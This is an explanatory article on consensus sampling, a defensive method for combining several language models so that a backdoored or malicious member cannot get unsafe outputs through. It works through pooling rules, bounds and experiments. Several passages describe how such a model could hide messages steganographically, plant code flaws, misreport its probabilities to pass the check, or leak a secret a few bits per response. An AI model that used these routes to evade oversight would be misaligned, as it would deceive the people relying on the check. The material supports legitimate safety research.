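# What safety through consensus costs in helpfulness and diversity when language models are combined

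## What does it mean to combine language models by consensus?

Combining language models by consensus means giving several models the same prompt and returning a response only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. This is meant to improve safety. If one model has a hidden fault or someone has tampered with it, the combined system should rarely return a response that only that model would produce, even if nobody knows beforehand which model is bad. However, the system may leave requests unanswered, and its answers may be worse than those of the best single model.

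The basic rules for combining generative models by consensus come from work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to stop a model from reproducing protected works it had memorised. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) extended the idea to models that may be actively malicious in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Both papers treat a model as a list of probabilities.

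### Probabilities for tokens and for whole responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as typical pieces. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model completing a short phrase gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. To write, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

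The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_L \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{L-1})$$

A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. A response of a hundred tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The probability of a long text means little by itself, so it is more useful to look at the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the same text.

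All possible responses to a prompt, with their probabilities, form the model's output distribution for that prompt. (It depends on the sampling settings too: a low "temperature" shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, as *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) explains.)

The multiplication also works for a text that the model did not write. Writing is slow because the model needs each token before it can compute the next one, but a single pass through the model gives the log-probability of every token in a finished text. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on this. One model can therefore write a response, and a second model can compute the probability that it would have written exactly those words given the same prompt. People cannot do this. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, remarked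 that nobody can look at a picture of a cat and state the probability of having drawn exactly that cat.

If two models independently wrote the same response, that would be a good reason to return it, because even if one model is malicious, the other produced the same words. But two models practically never write the same long free-form answer, so Kalai and colleagues compare probabilities instead. If the second model would have written the response with nearly the same probability as the first, returning it adds little danger beyond that of using the second model alone.

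### Four rules and one unsafe response

The models in a combination are called its member models. For example, a combination might have two member models, A and B. Model A gives one unsafe response, such as a program with a deliberate security hole, a probability of 0.90, and model B gives it 0.01.

The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 0.455. Averaging them is equivalent to choosing a model by coin toss and returning its output. This rule is the uniform mixture, the usual baseline without consensus. Model B's low probability can at most halve the danger. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) calls the rule a "random dictatorship" and points out that even a member that assigns an outcome a probability of exactly zero cannot block it if the others assign it high probability.

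The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about 0.095. It gives more weight to low probabilities, which is one reason *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives for using it to pool experts' forecasts. A member can veto a response outright only by giving it a probability of exactly zero. Lee and colleagues credit the rule with an absolute veto, but their own theory assumes that no probability is zero. When a member gives the unsafe response a probability of 0.01, the geometric mean still makes that response more than nine times as likely as the member would.

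The minimum is 0.01, which is model B's probability, and raising model A's probability doesn't change it. Of the rules so far, only this one lets a single cautious model veto an output by giving it a small probability as well as by giving it zero.

The pointwise median takes the middle of the probabilities that the models give each response. With two models this equals the arithmetic mean, so the rule differs from averaging only when there are three or more. Suppose model A gives a response probability 0.90 and model B gives it 0.01. If model C also gives it 0.01, the median is 0.01, while the arithmetic mean is 0.307 and the geometric mean 0.045. If model C gives it 0.90, the median is 0.90. The median therefore stays low only when a majority of the models are cautious about the response. This is because, when more than half of the models are safe, the median always lies between the lowest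 and highest probabilities the safe models give. Kalai and colleagues use this to bound the median rule's risk, meaning the probability of returning something from a given set of unsafe responses. They also concede that nobody knows how to sample from the median distribution efficiently.

Probabilities over all responses must add up to 1. Arithmetic means of the models' probabilities always do, but minimums and geometric means generally add up to less. Suppose only two responses are possible, the unsafe one and a harmless one, so that model A gives the harmless response a probability of 0.10 and model B gives it 0.99.

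| Rule | Unsafe response | Harmless response | Sum | Unsafe response after rescaling to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.455 | 0.545 | 1.00 | 0.455 |
| Geometric mean | 0.095 | 0.315 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Under the minimum rule, the probabilities add up to only 0.11. The system can treat the missing 0.89 as abstention, returning nothing 89% of the time, which keeps its risk at 0.01. Or it can divide every probability by 0.11 and always answer, which raises its risk to about 0.09. That is a tenth of model A's risk and nine times model B's.

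The sum of the minimums, 0.11 here, is the overlap between the two models, the probability that their distributions share. Vyas and colleagues proved that rescaling the minimum can raise the probability of any event to at most the safe model's probability divided by the overlap, and in this small case the bound is exact. In their own example, two models each assign half their probability to reproducing a memorised work, a different work for each model, and the other half to the same ordinary outputs. The minimum is zero for both memorised works and stays zero when divided by the overlap of one half, so the rescaled system returns only ordinary outputs and never has to abstain. Rescaling does harm where the cautious model's probability is small but not zero, and the harm grows as the overlap shrinks.

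### What averaging leaves in place

A developer can end up averaging models without choosing to. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who fine-tunes (further trains) a model on datasets from several suppliers, any of which may be faulty. A natural precaution is to train one model per dataset, then train a final model with a penalty for straying from any of them. The standard measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. Narang and colleagues show that with two source models the penalty, taken alone, is smallest at the geometric mean in one direction and at the arithmetic mean in the other. Lee and colleagues derive the same two results for any number of weighted models.

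So what does an average do with a change that only one model has made? Let the original model give some token a probability $\pi_0$. Fine-tuning raises it to $(1+\delta)\pi_0$ in model A and leaves it alone in model B. The arithmetic mean is then

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\pi_0,$$

which keeps exactly half of the increase. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{1+\delta}\,\pi_0$ before rescaling. Since geometric means summed over all tokens never exceed 1, rescaling can only push the figure up, and the result is at least $\sqrt{1+\delta}\,\pi_0$. For small $\delta$ this is again about half of the increase. The minimum's raw score stays at $\pi_0$.

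The worked case fits the same formulas if model B's 0.01 is the original value. Model A has then raised the probability 90-fold. The arithmetic mean keeps a 45.5-fold increase and the geometric mean, before rescaling, keeps about a 9.5-fold one. Adding unchanged models shrinks the increase but doesn't remove it. With nine unchanged models and one altered one, the arithmetic mean is still 9.9 times the original value and the raw geometric mean about 1.6 times. The geometric mean therefore dampens such increases fairly well when the group is large and mostly unaltered, though the lemma shows that it can't guarantee this protection. The result covers only the penalty. In actual training, the final model also fits the pooled data, which may counteract a particular increase or, if the data are poisoned, add to it.

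### Why anyone would pay for a veto

A simpler alternative is to inspect each response and discard the bad ones. This is sensible for many harms, but it fails for those that inspection can't detect. Kalai and colleagues concentrate on two of these: steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary-looking text or picture, and security flaws deliberately planted in long programs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, cryptographers have built hiding schemes whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary ones. There are comparable hardness results for detecting malicious code. These results apply to any inspector with realistic computing power, however clever.

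Kalai and colleagues give the example of three generated pictures of a horse running through a meadow, one of which encodes a fictitious credit card number. All three look equally innocent, but the model that made the picture with the hidden number gives it a far higher probability than either of the other models does.

Training data can also change a model in ways that are hard to predict from reading the data. Narang and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned a model on bird names, at first overlooking that the names were archaic. The model then behaved in unrelated contexts as if it were the nineteenth century. In other experiments, number sequences with no visible connection to animals passed on a preference for a particular animal to a model trained on them. A filter needs a signature to search for, and the people who assembled the data did not know there was one.

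A second reason consensus suits such harms is that they are rare in a healthy model. The guarantee Kalai describes limits the risk to some multiple of the safer model's risk. He supposes that present models might succumb to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round their safety training) about 5% of the time. Ten times that is 50%, which makes the guarantee worth very little. By contrast, the hidden credit card numbers in the experiments by Kalai and colleagues took 67 bits, and an ordinary output would match a given 67-bit message by chance roughly once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Ten times that probability is still negligible. Consensus doesn't help if all the models share the fault, because a response that every model is likely to produce passes all the consensus rules.

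The veto also blocks excellent responses. If one model finds a brilliant answer that no other model would have written, consensus rejects it just as it would a planted one. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss as inherent, because the lone "genius" may be the malicious model. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator adopted by the American standards body NIST. By their account, it looked like the most elegant and best-designed option of its time, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor that the National Security Agency had put there. A rule that uses only probabilities cannot tell brilliance from sabotage in such cases, though one may doubt how often the two look alike in practice.

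### Four costs

The most visible drawback is that some requests go unanswered. In the worked example, a strict minimum rule returns nothing 89% of the time, and it would never return anything for two models with no responses in common. A system can answer more often by rescaling, but this increases risk, as the table shows.

Consensus can make answers worse in ways that are hard to notice, because the rules reward agreement, which is only loosely related to quality. If model A produces a proof with probability 0.30 and model B produces it with probability 0.001, a rule that takes the lower probability scores the proof at 0.001, however good it is. Answers that need a useful skill one of the models never learned also score low.

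Consensus can also reduce variety. If two models each spread their probability evenly over ten phrasings of an answer, and two of those phrasings are shared, the uniform mixture can return any of eighteen phrasings, but the minimum rule can return only the two shared ones. Few users would mind this for a factual question, but a user who asked for story ideas could lose most of what they wanted.

Finally, consensus requires more computation. Every member model must score every candidate response, and exact rescaling would need a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of a hundred tokens. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that the minimum and geometric-mean rules may be hard to implement for models that write token by token. Practical systems avoid the sum over all responses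 in one of two ways. Some draw complete responses and test them one at a time, which can take many draws. Others apply the rule at each token, which reduces the sum to the vocabulary but requires running every member model at every step.

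## How does consensus sampling trade answers for safety?

Consensus sampling, the algorithm that Kalai and colleagues propose, draws complete responses and tests them one at a time. The developer has k member models and chooses two numbers. One is s, the number of member models that the developer assumes are safe, without having to know which ones they are. The other is R, the maximum number of sampling rounds. For a given prompt, the system works as follows:

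1. It picks one of the k member models at random, and that model writes a response. This amounts to a draw from the uniform mixture.
2. Every member model computes the probability that it would have written exactly that response.
3. The system divides the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k, and returns the response with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. Otherwise it discards the response and starts a new round. After R failed rounds it abstains.

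If $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$ are the models' probabilities for a response $y$ in ascending order, the chance of accepting $y$ is

$$\alpha(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}$$

The ratio never exceeds 1, because the mean of the smallest few numbers can't exceed the mean of all of them. It equals 1 when every model gives the response the same probability. It is close to 0 when one model would probably write the response and the others almost certainly would not, as you would expect with a planted response.

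In each round, the system writes one response and computes k probabilities, one for each model. With three models and R = 3, it writes at most three responses and computes at most nine probabilities, whereas the uniform mixture writes one response and computes none. Writing takes most of the time. The rounds don't depend on one another, so a system with enough hardware could save time, though not computation, by running them all at once and returning the first success.

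### Three models and four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and D is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are safe in the sense that each gives D a probability of only 0.01. Model 3 is malicious and gives D a probability of 0.90. The developer sets s = 2.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
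| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 75% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.150 | 64% |
| C | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.095 | 75% |
| D (unsafe) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3.3% |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 | |

The uniform mixture returns D 30.7% of the time. Consensus sampling draws D just as often but accepts it in only 3.3% of those cases, so a single round returns D 1% of the time. It returns A 25% of the time, B 15% and C 9.5%. In the remaining 49.5% of cases, it returns nothing.

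About 30 of those 49.5 percentage points are draws of D, which the system was right to discard. The other 20 are harmless responses that it discarded because model 3 gave them little or no probability. In his talk, Kalai called abstention "the catch", though he said it isn't the worst way for a system to fail.

More rounds recover most of the lost answers. At R = 3 the system abstains only when three rounds in a row fail, which happens with probability $0.495^3$, or about 12%. The risk rises from 1% to about 1.7%, still far below the mixture's 30.7%.

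### Where the two formulas come from

Both the abstention rate and the limit on risk follow from one cancellation. Write $f(y)$ for the mean of all k probabilities and $g(y)$ for the mean of the s smallest. A round draws $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and accepts it with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so it returns $y$ with probability

$$f(y)\cdot\frac{g(y)}{f(y)} = g(y)$$

If model 3 raises its probability for D further, the system draws D more often but accepts it proportionally less often, so the probability of drawing and accepting D stays at 0.01.

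Adding up $g(y)$ over all possible responses gives the probability that a round returns anything at all. Kalai and colleagues call this sum $Z$, and in the example it is 0.505. A round therefore fails with probability $1 - Z$. The rounds are independent and identical, so all R of them fail with probability exactly

$$(1 - Z)^R$$

For the risk, let $U$ be the set of unsafe responses. One round returns something in $U$ with probability $\sum_{y \in U} g(y)$. The system runs at most R rounds, so its total risk is at most R times that sum. Now take the s models with the lowest risk. For any single response, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from these particular s models, simply because they are the smallest. Adding this up over $U$ gives

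$$\text{risk} \;\le\; R \cdot \big(\text{mean risk of the } s \text{ safest models}\big)$$

The two safe models in the example have a mean risk of 1%, so the system's risk at R = 3 is at most 3%. The true risk is lower, at 1.7%, because the system often finds an answer before the third round.

The inequality holds for every set of responses, so nobody has to specify $U$, and it covers even hidden messages and planted security holes that no one has thought to look for. It does require the models' true probabilities, which Kalai and colleagues assume are available. If model 3 wrote D 90% of the time but reported a probability of 0.01, all three models would appear to agree on D, and the system would accept it every time. In practice, whoever runs the system should therefore sample from each model's token probabilities themselves rather than rely on a supplier to report them.

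The formulas also show that R doesn't change the proportions of the four responses among the answers, so about 2% of the answers that users receive are unsafe whether R is 1 or 100. A low R reduces risk only because the method answers fewer requests. Resending a prompt after an abstention in effect raises R, so three attempts at R = 1 carry the same risk as one attempt at R = 3. Kalai and colleagues list this build-up of risk over repeated use as one of the method's limitations.

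### Choosing s and R

The setting of s fixes which models the guarantee uses for comparison. With R held at 3, the example gives the following:

| s | Z | Abstention | Risk | Guaranteed ceiling on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 70.5% | 2.7% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.505 | 12.1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 30.7% | 92% |

At s = 3 the two means in the acceptance ratio are equal, so the system accepts every draw and is the same as the uniform mixture. At s = 1 it uses only the smallest probability, which makes it the minimum rule with repeated attempts.

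Kalai and colleagues write that a smaller s gives safer outputs. This holds for a single round, because the mean of the smallest probabilities never rises as s falls, but it can fail over several rounds. In the table, s = 1 leaves most requests unanswered and still returns D more often than s = 2 does. Model 3 gives B and C a probability of zero, which blocks them completely when s = 1. The system therefore keeps drawing, and each draw is another chance to return D. About 9% of the answers it does give are unsafe. Lowering s to 1 has no benefit in this example, although a developer who could trust only one of the three models would have no better choice of s.

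Setting s too high is worse. If model 2 were also malicious and gave D a probability of 0.90, the two safest models would have a mean risk of 45.5%, and the guarantee at s = 2 would be worthless. An attacker would therefore have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s models for it to get through, which means at least two of three models when s = 2.

A malicious model can also try to make the system useless. Suppose model 3 puts all its probability on a fifth response that the others never write. At s = 1, the smallest probability is then zero for every response, so the system never answers. At s = 2, $Z$ falls only to 0.45, half the 0.90 overlap between models 1 and 2. Kalai and colleagues prove that an attacker can't push it any lower. When s is more than half of k, $Z$ is always at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s. This limit on abstention requires that majority,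 although the risk bound does not.

The division by s can make abstention much more likely. Even if models 1 and 2 were identical, a third model that shared none of their outputs could hold $Z$ at one half, and a single round would fail half the time. If the two safe models overlap by only 0.2, the probability of abstaining after $R$ rounds is guaranteed only to be at most $0.9^R$. Getting that bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, which raises the ceiling on risk to 22 times the safe models' mean risk.

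For harms as rare as an accidental 67-bit match, computing costs will probably limit the number of rounds, R, before the risk does. But for a harm that safe models cause 1% of the time, 22 rounds already allow a risk of 22%.

R also limits hidden messages in a second way. Kalai and colleagues show that the system's output has the same distribution as the output of a simpler procedure, in which the safe models write R candidates and the unsafe models can influence only which candidate, if any, is returned. With R + 1 possible outcomes, one response can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of hidden information beyond what the safe models would have revealed anyway. At R = 3 this is two bits. A malicious model would therefore need at least 34 responses to leak a 67-bit card number, which makes the leak harder but still possible in a system that answers thousands of prompts a day.

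Kalai and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for cases where $Z$ is very small. The system multiplies each acceptance probability by $2^L$, capping it at 1, which raises the ceiling on risk by the same factor. With $L = 1$, a single round of the example abstains 28.7% of the time and has a risk of 2%. Two ordinary rounds abstain 24.5% of the time and have a risk of 1.5%, so the shortcut saves computation but slightly increases both abstention and risk. They defend such loose settings by arguing that an attacker who doesn't know the safe models' probabilities will rarely come close to the worst case. That is plausible, but it replaces part of the guarantee with a guess about the attacker.

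### What the optimality theorem covers

Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule can answer more often than consensus sampling at the same level of risk, if risk is measured by a worst-case factor, $F$. Each response has a ratio: the probability that the system returns it, divided by the mean probability that the $s$ models least likely to produce it give it. $F$ is the largest of these ratios. The system could be up to $F$ times as likely as the safe models to cause harm, and it would reach that limit if the unsafe response were the one with the largest ratio and the safe models were the $s$ models least likely to produce it.

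The core of the proof is short. By the definition of $F$, the system returns each response $y$ with a probability of at most $F \cdot g(y)$. Add this up over all responses. The left side is the coverage, the share of requests that receive an answer, and the right side is $F \cdot Z$. Therefore

$$F \ge \frac{\text{coverage}}{Z}$$

A rule that never abstains has a coverage of 1, so its worst-case risk factor is at least $1/Z$, which is 1.98 in the example. This bound also applies to the variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which always answers and was proposed in response to how often consensus sampling abstains.

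Equality holds only when the system returns responses in proportion to $g(y)$, which consensus sampling does at every R. At R = 3 it answers 87.9% of requests with a factor of 1.74, and no other rule can improve one of these figures without worsening the other. It also runs 1.74 rounds on average, because each round it reaches adds the same amount of risk. Coverage rises in proportion to both computation and risk.

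The theorem does not take answer quality into account. Consensus sampling is "optimal" only in the sense that no rule wastes fewer answers for a given worst-case guarantee. Suppose that B is the correct answer to the user's question and A is a common mistake. Models 1 and 2 give B with a mean probability of 35%, but consensus sampling at R = 3 returns B for only 26% of requests, partly because it sometimes abstains and partly because model 3 never writes B. A rule that favoured B would serve the user better, but it would be inferior by the theorem's standard because it would have a worse risk factor for its coverage.

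An option with a lower worst-case factor can also have a higher actual risk. Model 1 on its own answers every request and returns D only 1% of the time, which is half the risk of consensus sampling with unlimited rounds. But its worst-case factor is 2, slightly above the 1.98 for consensus sampling, because the factor must also cover the case where B is the unsafe response and model 3, which never returns B, is one of the two safe models. A developer with good reason to trust model 1 would do better to use it alone, since consensus sampling is meant for developers who can't tell which model to trust.

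### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm without any language models. Three sources, two safe and one malicious, produced strings of 64 zeros and ones. One safe source chose every string with equal probability, while the other gave each digit a 52% chance of being a one. The malicious source also chose at random, except that the digits at m secret positions always spelled out a hidden message. Any output whose digits at those positions matched the message was unsafe. They tried messages of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits and values of R from 1 to 5, with 20,000 trials for each combination.

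The results matched the theory. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, and larger values of R lowered abstention. The method is limited for one-bit messages because an honest random string matches the message half the time, which makes the safe sources "unsafe" by this definition. At R = 5, the formulas give an unsafe rate of about 70% for one-bit messages, slightly above the uniform mixture's 67%.

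A 16-bit message appears by chance in one honest string in 65,536. The uniform mixture would return such a message about a third of the time, whereas consensus sampling at R = 1 should return it, on average, less than once in 20,000 trials. The simulation can therefore show that the risk at that length is low, but is too small to measure it. The loss of answers is clearer. Although the safe sources overlap by about 0.87, the formula gives an abstention rate of about 56% at R = 1 and 6% at R = 5, because the malicious source assigns zero probability to nearly everything the safe ones produce.

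The other experiment used real images. Kalai and colleagues took Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that produces pictures as sequences of tokens, and gave it 30 short prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were the ordinary model. The third used a published technique to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in its pictures, and a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of them. The uniform mixture draws on each source equally often, so a third of its outputs would contain a hidden number. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no pictures with a hidden number at any R.

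| R | Measured abstention | 95% interval | Abstention by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20–56% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 10–42% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 2–27% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0–12% | 6.25% |

The last column follows from the design of the test. The ordinary sources are identical and the third shares almost nothing with them, so $Z$ is one half. All four measurements are consistent with this value, but the 0% at R = 4 looks like mild luck. If the true rate is 6.25%, a run of 30 prompts will show no abstentions about one time in seven. The test therefore doesn't show that four rounds are enough to answer every prompt.

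The interval for unsafe outputs is just as wide, from 0% to 12%, so the data alone don't rule out a secret in one picture in ten. The risk bound, together with the tiny chance of an accidental match, is the reason to believe the true rate is close to zero.

Kalai and colleagues call the image test a sanity check and deliberately made its adversary simple. For each prompt and secret key, the malicious source assigned probability 1 to a single picture, which made its output about as conspicuous as possible. A subtler adversary would spread its probability over many pictures, but the risk bound would still hold because it depends only on the safe models.

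A more serious limitation is that the ordinary sources are identical, whereas separately trained language models may share very little probability on long answers. When Narang and colleagues ran consensus sampling on two language models they had trained to begin their responses with different words, it abstained on every request.

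## How often do models agree enough to give an answer?

How often consensus sampling gives an answer depends mostly on how much the safe models overlap. For a set $S$ of two or more safe models, Kalai and colleagues define it by adding up, over all responses, the smallest probability that any model in the set gives:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{y} \min_{i \in S}\, p_i(y)$$

Adding a model to the set can lower this sum but never raise it.

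When s is more than half of k, the limit on abstention given earlier is $(1 - \Delta(S)/s)^R$. For three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 0.2, this is $0.9^R$.

Larger groups can abstain less often than this formula suggests. If k − s models are unsafe, only k − s + 1 of the safe ones need to overlap. Suppose four of five models are safe, and all four share only 0.1 of their probability, but two of them share 0.6. The formula above limits the abstention rate after twenty rounds to 60%. The sharper version uses 0.6 instead of 0.1, which lowers the limit to 4%.

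### Why long answers overlap less

A small difference at each word can add up to almost total disagreement over a long text. Suppose two models repeatedly and independently choose between "do not" and "don't", with each choice unaffected by earlier ones. Model A picks either form half the time, while model B picks "do not" 60% of the time. For a single choice, their overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. After 500 choices, model A has written "do not" about 250 times and model B about 300 times. Chance seldom moves either count by more than 25, so the models write largely different texts and their overlap falls to about 0.024.

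An upper limit on the overlap is easier to calculate. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product, so the overlap of two models is at most

$$\sum_{y} \sqrt{p_A(y)\, p_B(y)},$$

which statisticians call the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For independent choices, the coefficient of the whole text is the product of the coefficients of the single choices. Each choice here contributes $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.995$. The overlap is therefore at most about 0.08 after 500 choices and 0.006 after 1,000.

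With an overlap of 0.024 and a third, malicious model that shares no responses with A or B, the system needs about 190 rounds to bring abstention below 10%. The ceiling on risk is then about 190 times the safe models' mean risk.

But real models don't choose independently. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model takes account of what is already written. If the first half of a text uses one punctuation convention, the model will probably keep to it, even if it would have started with another. In the extreme case, the first choice between "do not" and "don't" determines the other 499, and the overlap stays at 0.9 however long the text is. Real texts fall between this case and fully independent choices. The argument is convincing for style, where writers are usually consistent. It is weaker for content, because the first example in an explanation often does little to determine the second.

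Adapting to the text so far also can't undo an early disagreement. Two models can write the same response only if they write the same first sentence, so their overlap on complete responses can't exceed their overlap on first sentences.

### Early measurements in copyright research

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak split the training data in two so that each protected work falls into only one half. They train one model on each half, so at least one model has never seen a given protected work. Their rule, CP-Δ (CP stands for copy protection), combines the models using either the rescaled minimum, which divides by the overlap, or the rescaled geometric mean, which divides by the Bhattacharyya coefficient.

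Vyas and colleagues express the bound on risk in bits. For the minimum version, an overlap of one half allows up to twice the safe model's risk, or one bit. An overlap of 1/1,024 allows up to 1,024 times that risk, or ten bits.

They tested the rule, applied one token at a time, on two pairs of language models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, using separate parts of a large collection of web text. With the minimum version, the bound averaged 0.508 bits per token for the smaller pair and 0.228 for the larger pair, or 13% and 7% of the models' uncertainty about the next token. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the original ones. For the larger pair, the prediction error (cross-entropy) fell from 3.2 to 3.16 with the minimum and to 3.13 with the geometric mean.

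Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that harmless models may overlap very little, even with identical training methods. But Vyas and colleagues measured only single tokens, where similarly trained models differ a little, and left the probabilities of whole texts to later work. Their results therefore don't establish how much the models overlap on a complete answer. Adding up 0.228 bits per token gives 22.8 bits for a hundred-token response, a factor of about seven million, but such sums can greatly exaggerate the disagreement. In the example of 500 choices, raising the single-choice overlap of 0.9 to the 500th power gives about $10^{-23}$, whereas the true overlap is 0.024.

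For images, Vyas and colleagues compared complete outputs, using a variant called CP-k. It samples an image from a model trained on all the data and accepts it only if that model's probability for the image is at most $2^k$ times the probability under each model trained on half the data. They planted many copies of two pictures in a dataset of small images and set k = 500. CP-k accepted 96.5% of the samples, and neither planted picture appeared among 2,000 accepted images.

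The factor of $2^{500}$ is so large partly because the comparison covers every intermediate step in producing the picture, as well as the finished picture. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model would reproduce a particular image exactly by chance with a probability of roughly $2^{-7680}$, so even after multiplying by $2^{500}$ the bound stays far below $2^{-7000}$. The same factor would make the bound useless for a hidden 67-bit card number, since $2^{500} \times 2^{-67}$ is far greater than 1.

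The guarantee also has gaps for copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the formal definition and still enable verbatim copying. It also notes that the definition guarantees nothing across many prompts.

### Coverage on short and long answers

Narang and colleagues tested consensus sampling on complete text responses. They call this whole-output consensus because it checks agreement once, on the finished response. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. All six learned from the same 1,122 examples of MASSIVE, a task in which the model reads a short command and returns the user's intent and the relevant details in a fixed format. The researchers also trained all six on the same 7,049 medical questions, but gave three of them harmful answers and the other three sound ones. They then combined four models at a time and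 allowed up to 20 rounds per request.

| Harmful and sound members | s | Intent requests answered | Correct, of all 360 | Correct, of those answered | Medical requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 80.3% | 88.7% | 2 of 80 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 78.1% | 87.5% | 1 of 80 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 79.7% | 88.3% | 1 of 80 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 87.2% | 87.2% | 78 of 80 |

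At s = 1, the system answered about 90% of the intent requests and under 2% of the medical ones, with the same models and the same number of rounds. One likely reason is length, since a medical answer could run to 1,024 tokens. Another is that intent answers had a fixed format, while medical answers could use any wording. The system rescaled each model's probabilities over only the tokens the format allowed, which removed many ways to disagree.

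Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because at s = 3 the system answered 78 of the 80 medical requests, one of them with harmful advice. At s = 1, any of the four members can block an answer, including the harmful ones, so coverage depends on the overlap of all four. At s = 3 with one harmful member, the sharper bound on abstention applies, and only two of the three sound members need to overlap. If all prompts were equally difficult, these results would imply that the system accepted about one medical draw in 1,200 at s = 1 and one in six at s = 3.

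The high coverage at s = 3 is largely due to the test's design. The three safe members were trained on identical data and differed only in their random seed, so independently developed models would probably overlap less. A fault in the shared data could also affect all three, and s = 3 is a safe setting only if three of the four members are safe.

On the intent task, whole-output consensus at s = 1 lost accuracy mainly by abstaining. It was right on 78% to 80% of all requests, but on about 88% of those it answered. Narang and colleagues' token-level rules, which check agreement at every token, were right on 86% to 88% of all requests. The comparison is imperfect because whole-output consensus sampled its candidates at temperature one, which sometimes produces less likely tokens, while the other methods used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Sampling seems to have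 done little harm, because at s = 3 the system also sampled at temperature one and still got 314 of 360 requests right, 25 more than the same four members got right at s = 1. The members could therefore probably have correctly answered most of the 34 requests that went unanswered at s = 1.

In the prefix test mentioned earlier, the members were two versions of another open model, Qwen3-8B. One had learned to begin its responses with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:", and both had learned to end with a joke. Whole-output consensus answered none of the 64 requests, even with up to 64 candidates for each. Most readers would have found the answers much alike apart from the opening word, but that word alone made the overlap almost zero. Token-level rules did produce answers, because they can drop a disputed word and continue.

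Coverage fell between these extremes in another experiment, which combined six members at s = 1. Five were trained on separate portions of a harmful medical dataset and one on sound advice. Within 20 rounds, the system answered 89 of 320 medical requests and 97 of 320 on other subjects. Medical coverage was 28%, compared with 1% or 2% in the four-member test, even though agreement should be harder to reach among six models than among four. The difference could be because each member was trained on much less medical data or because answers stopped at 256 tokens.

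The members' training also mattered in a test where two models had picked up a hidden preference for pandas or eagles from number sequences. Whole-output consensus rarely abstained in this test, but it kept more of the unwanted preference than one of the token-level rules did.

### What it might cost to raise overlap

Kalai and colleagues treat low overlap as the next research problem and suggest several remedies. One is to choose tasks that leave little room for different wording, such as yes-or-no decisions or requests for a chemical formula, so that models that agree on the answer will also overlap. Restricting tasks this way doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it rules out essays, advice and long programs. Hidden security flaws in long programs are one of the main reasons for using consensus.

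A developer could also run one model several times with different standing instructions, each warning against a different kind of harm. The overlap would probably be high, but every copy would have the same weights, so they would share any backdoor. Consensus requires models that agree on good answers but fail independently, and most ways of raising overlap also make the models' failures more alike.

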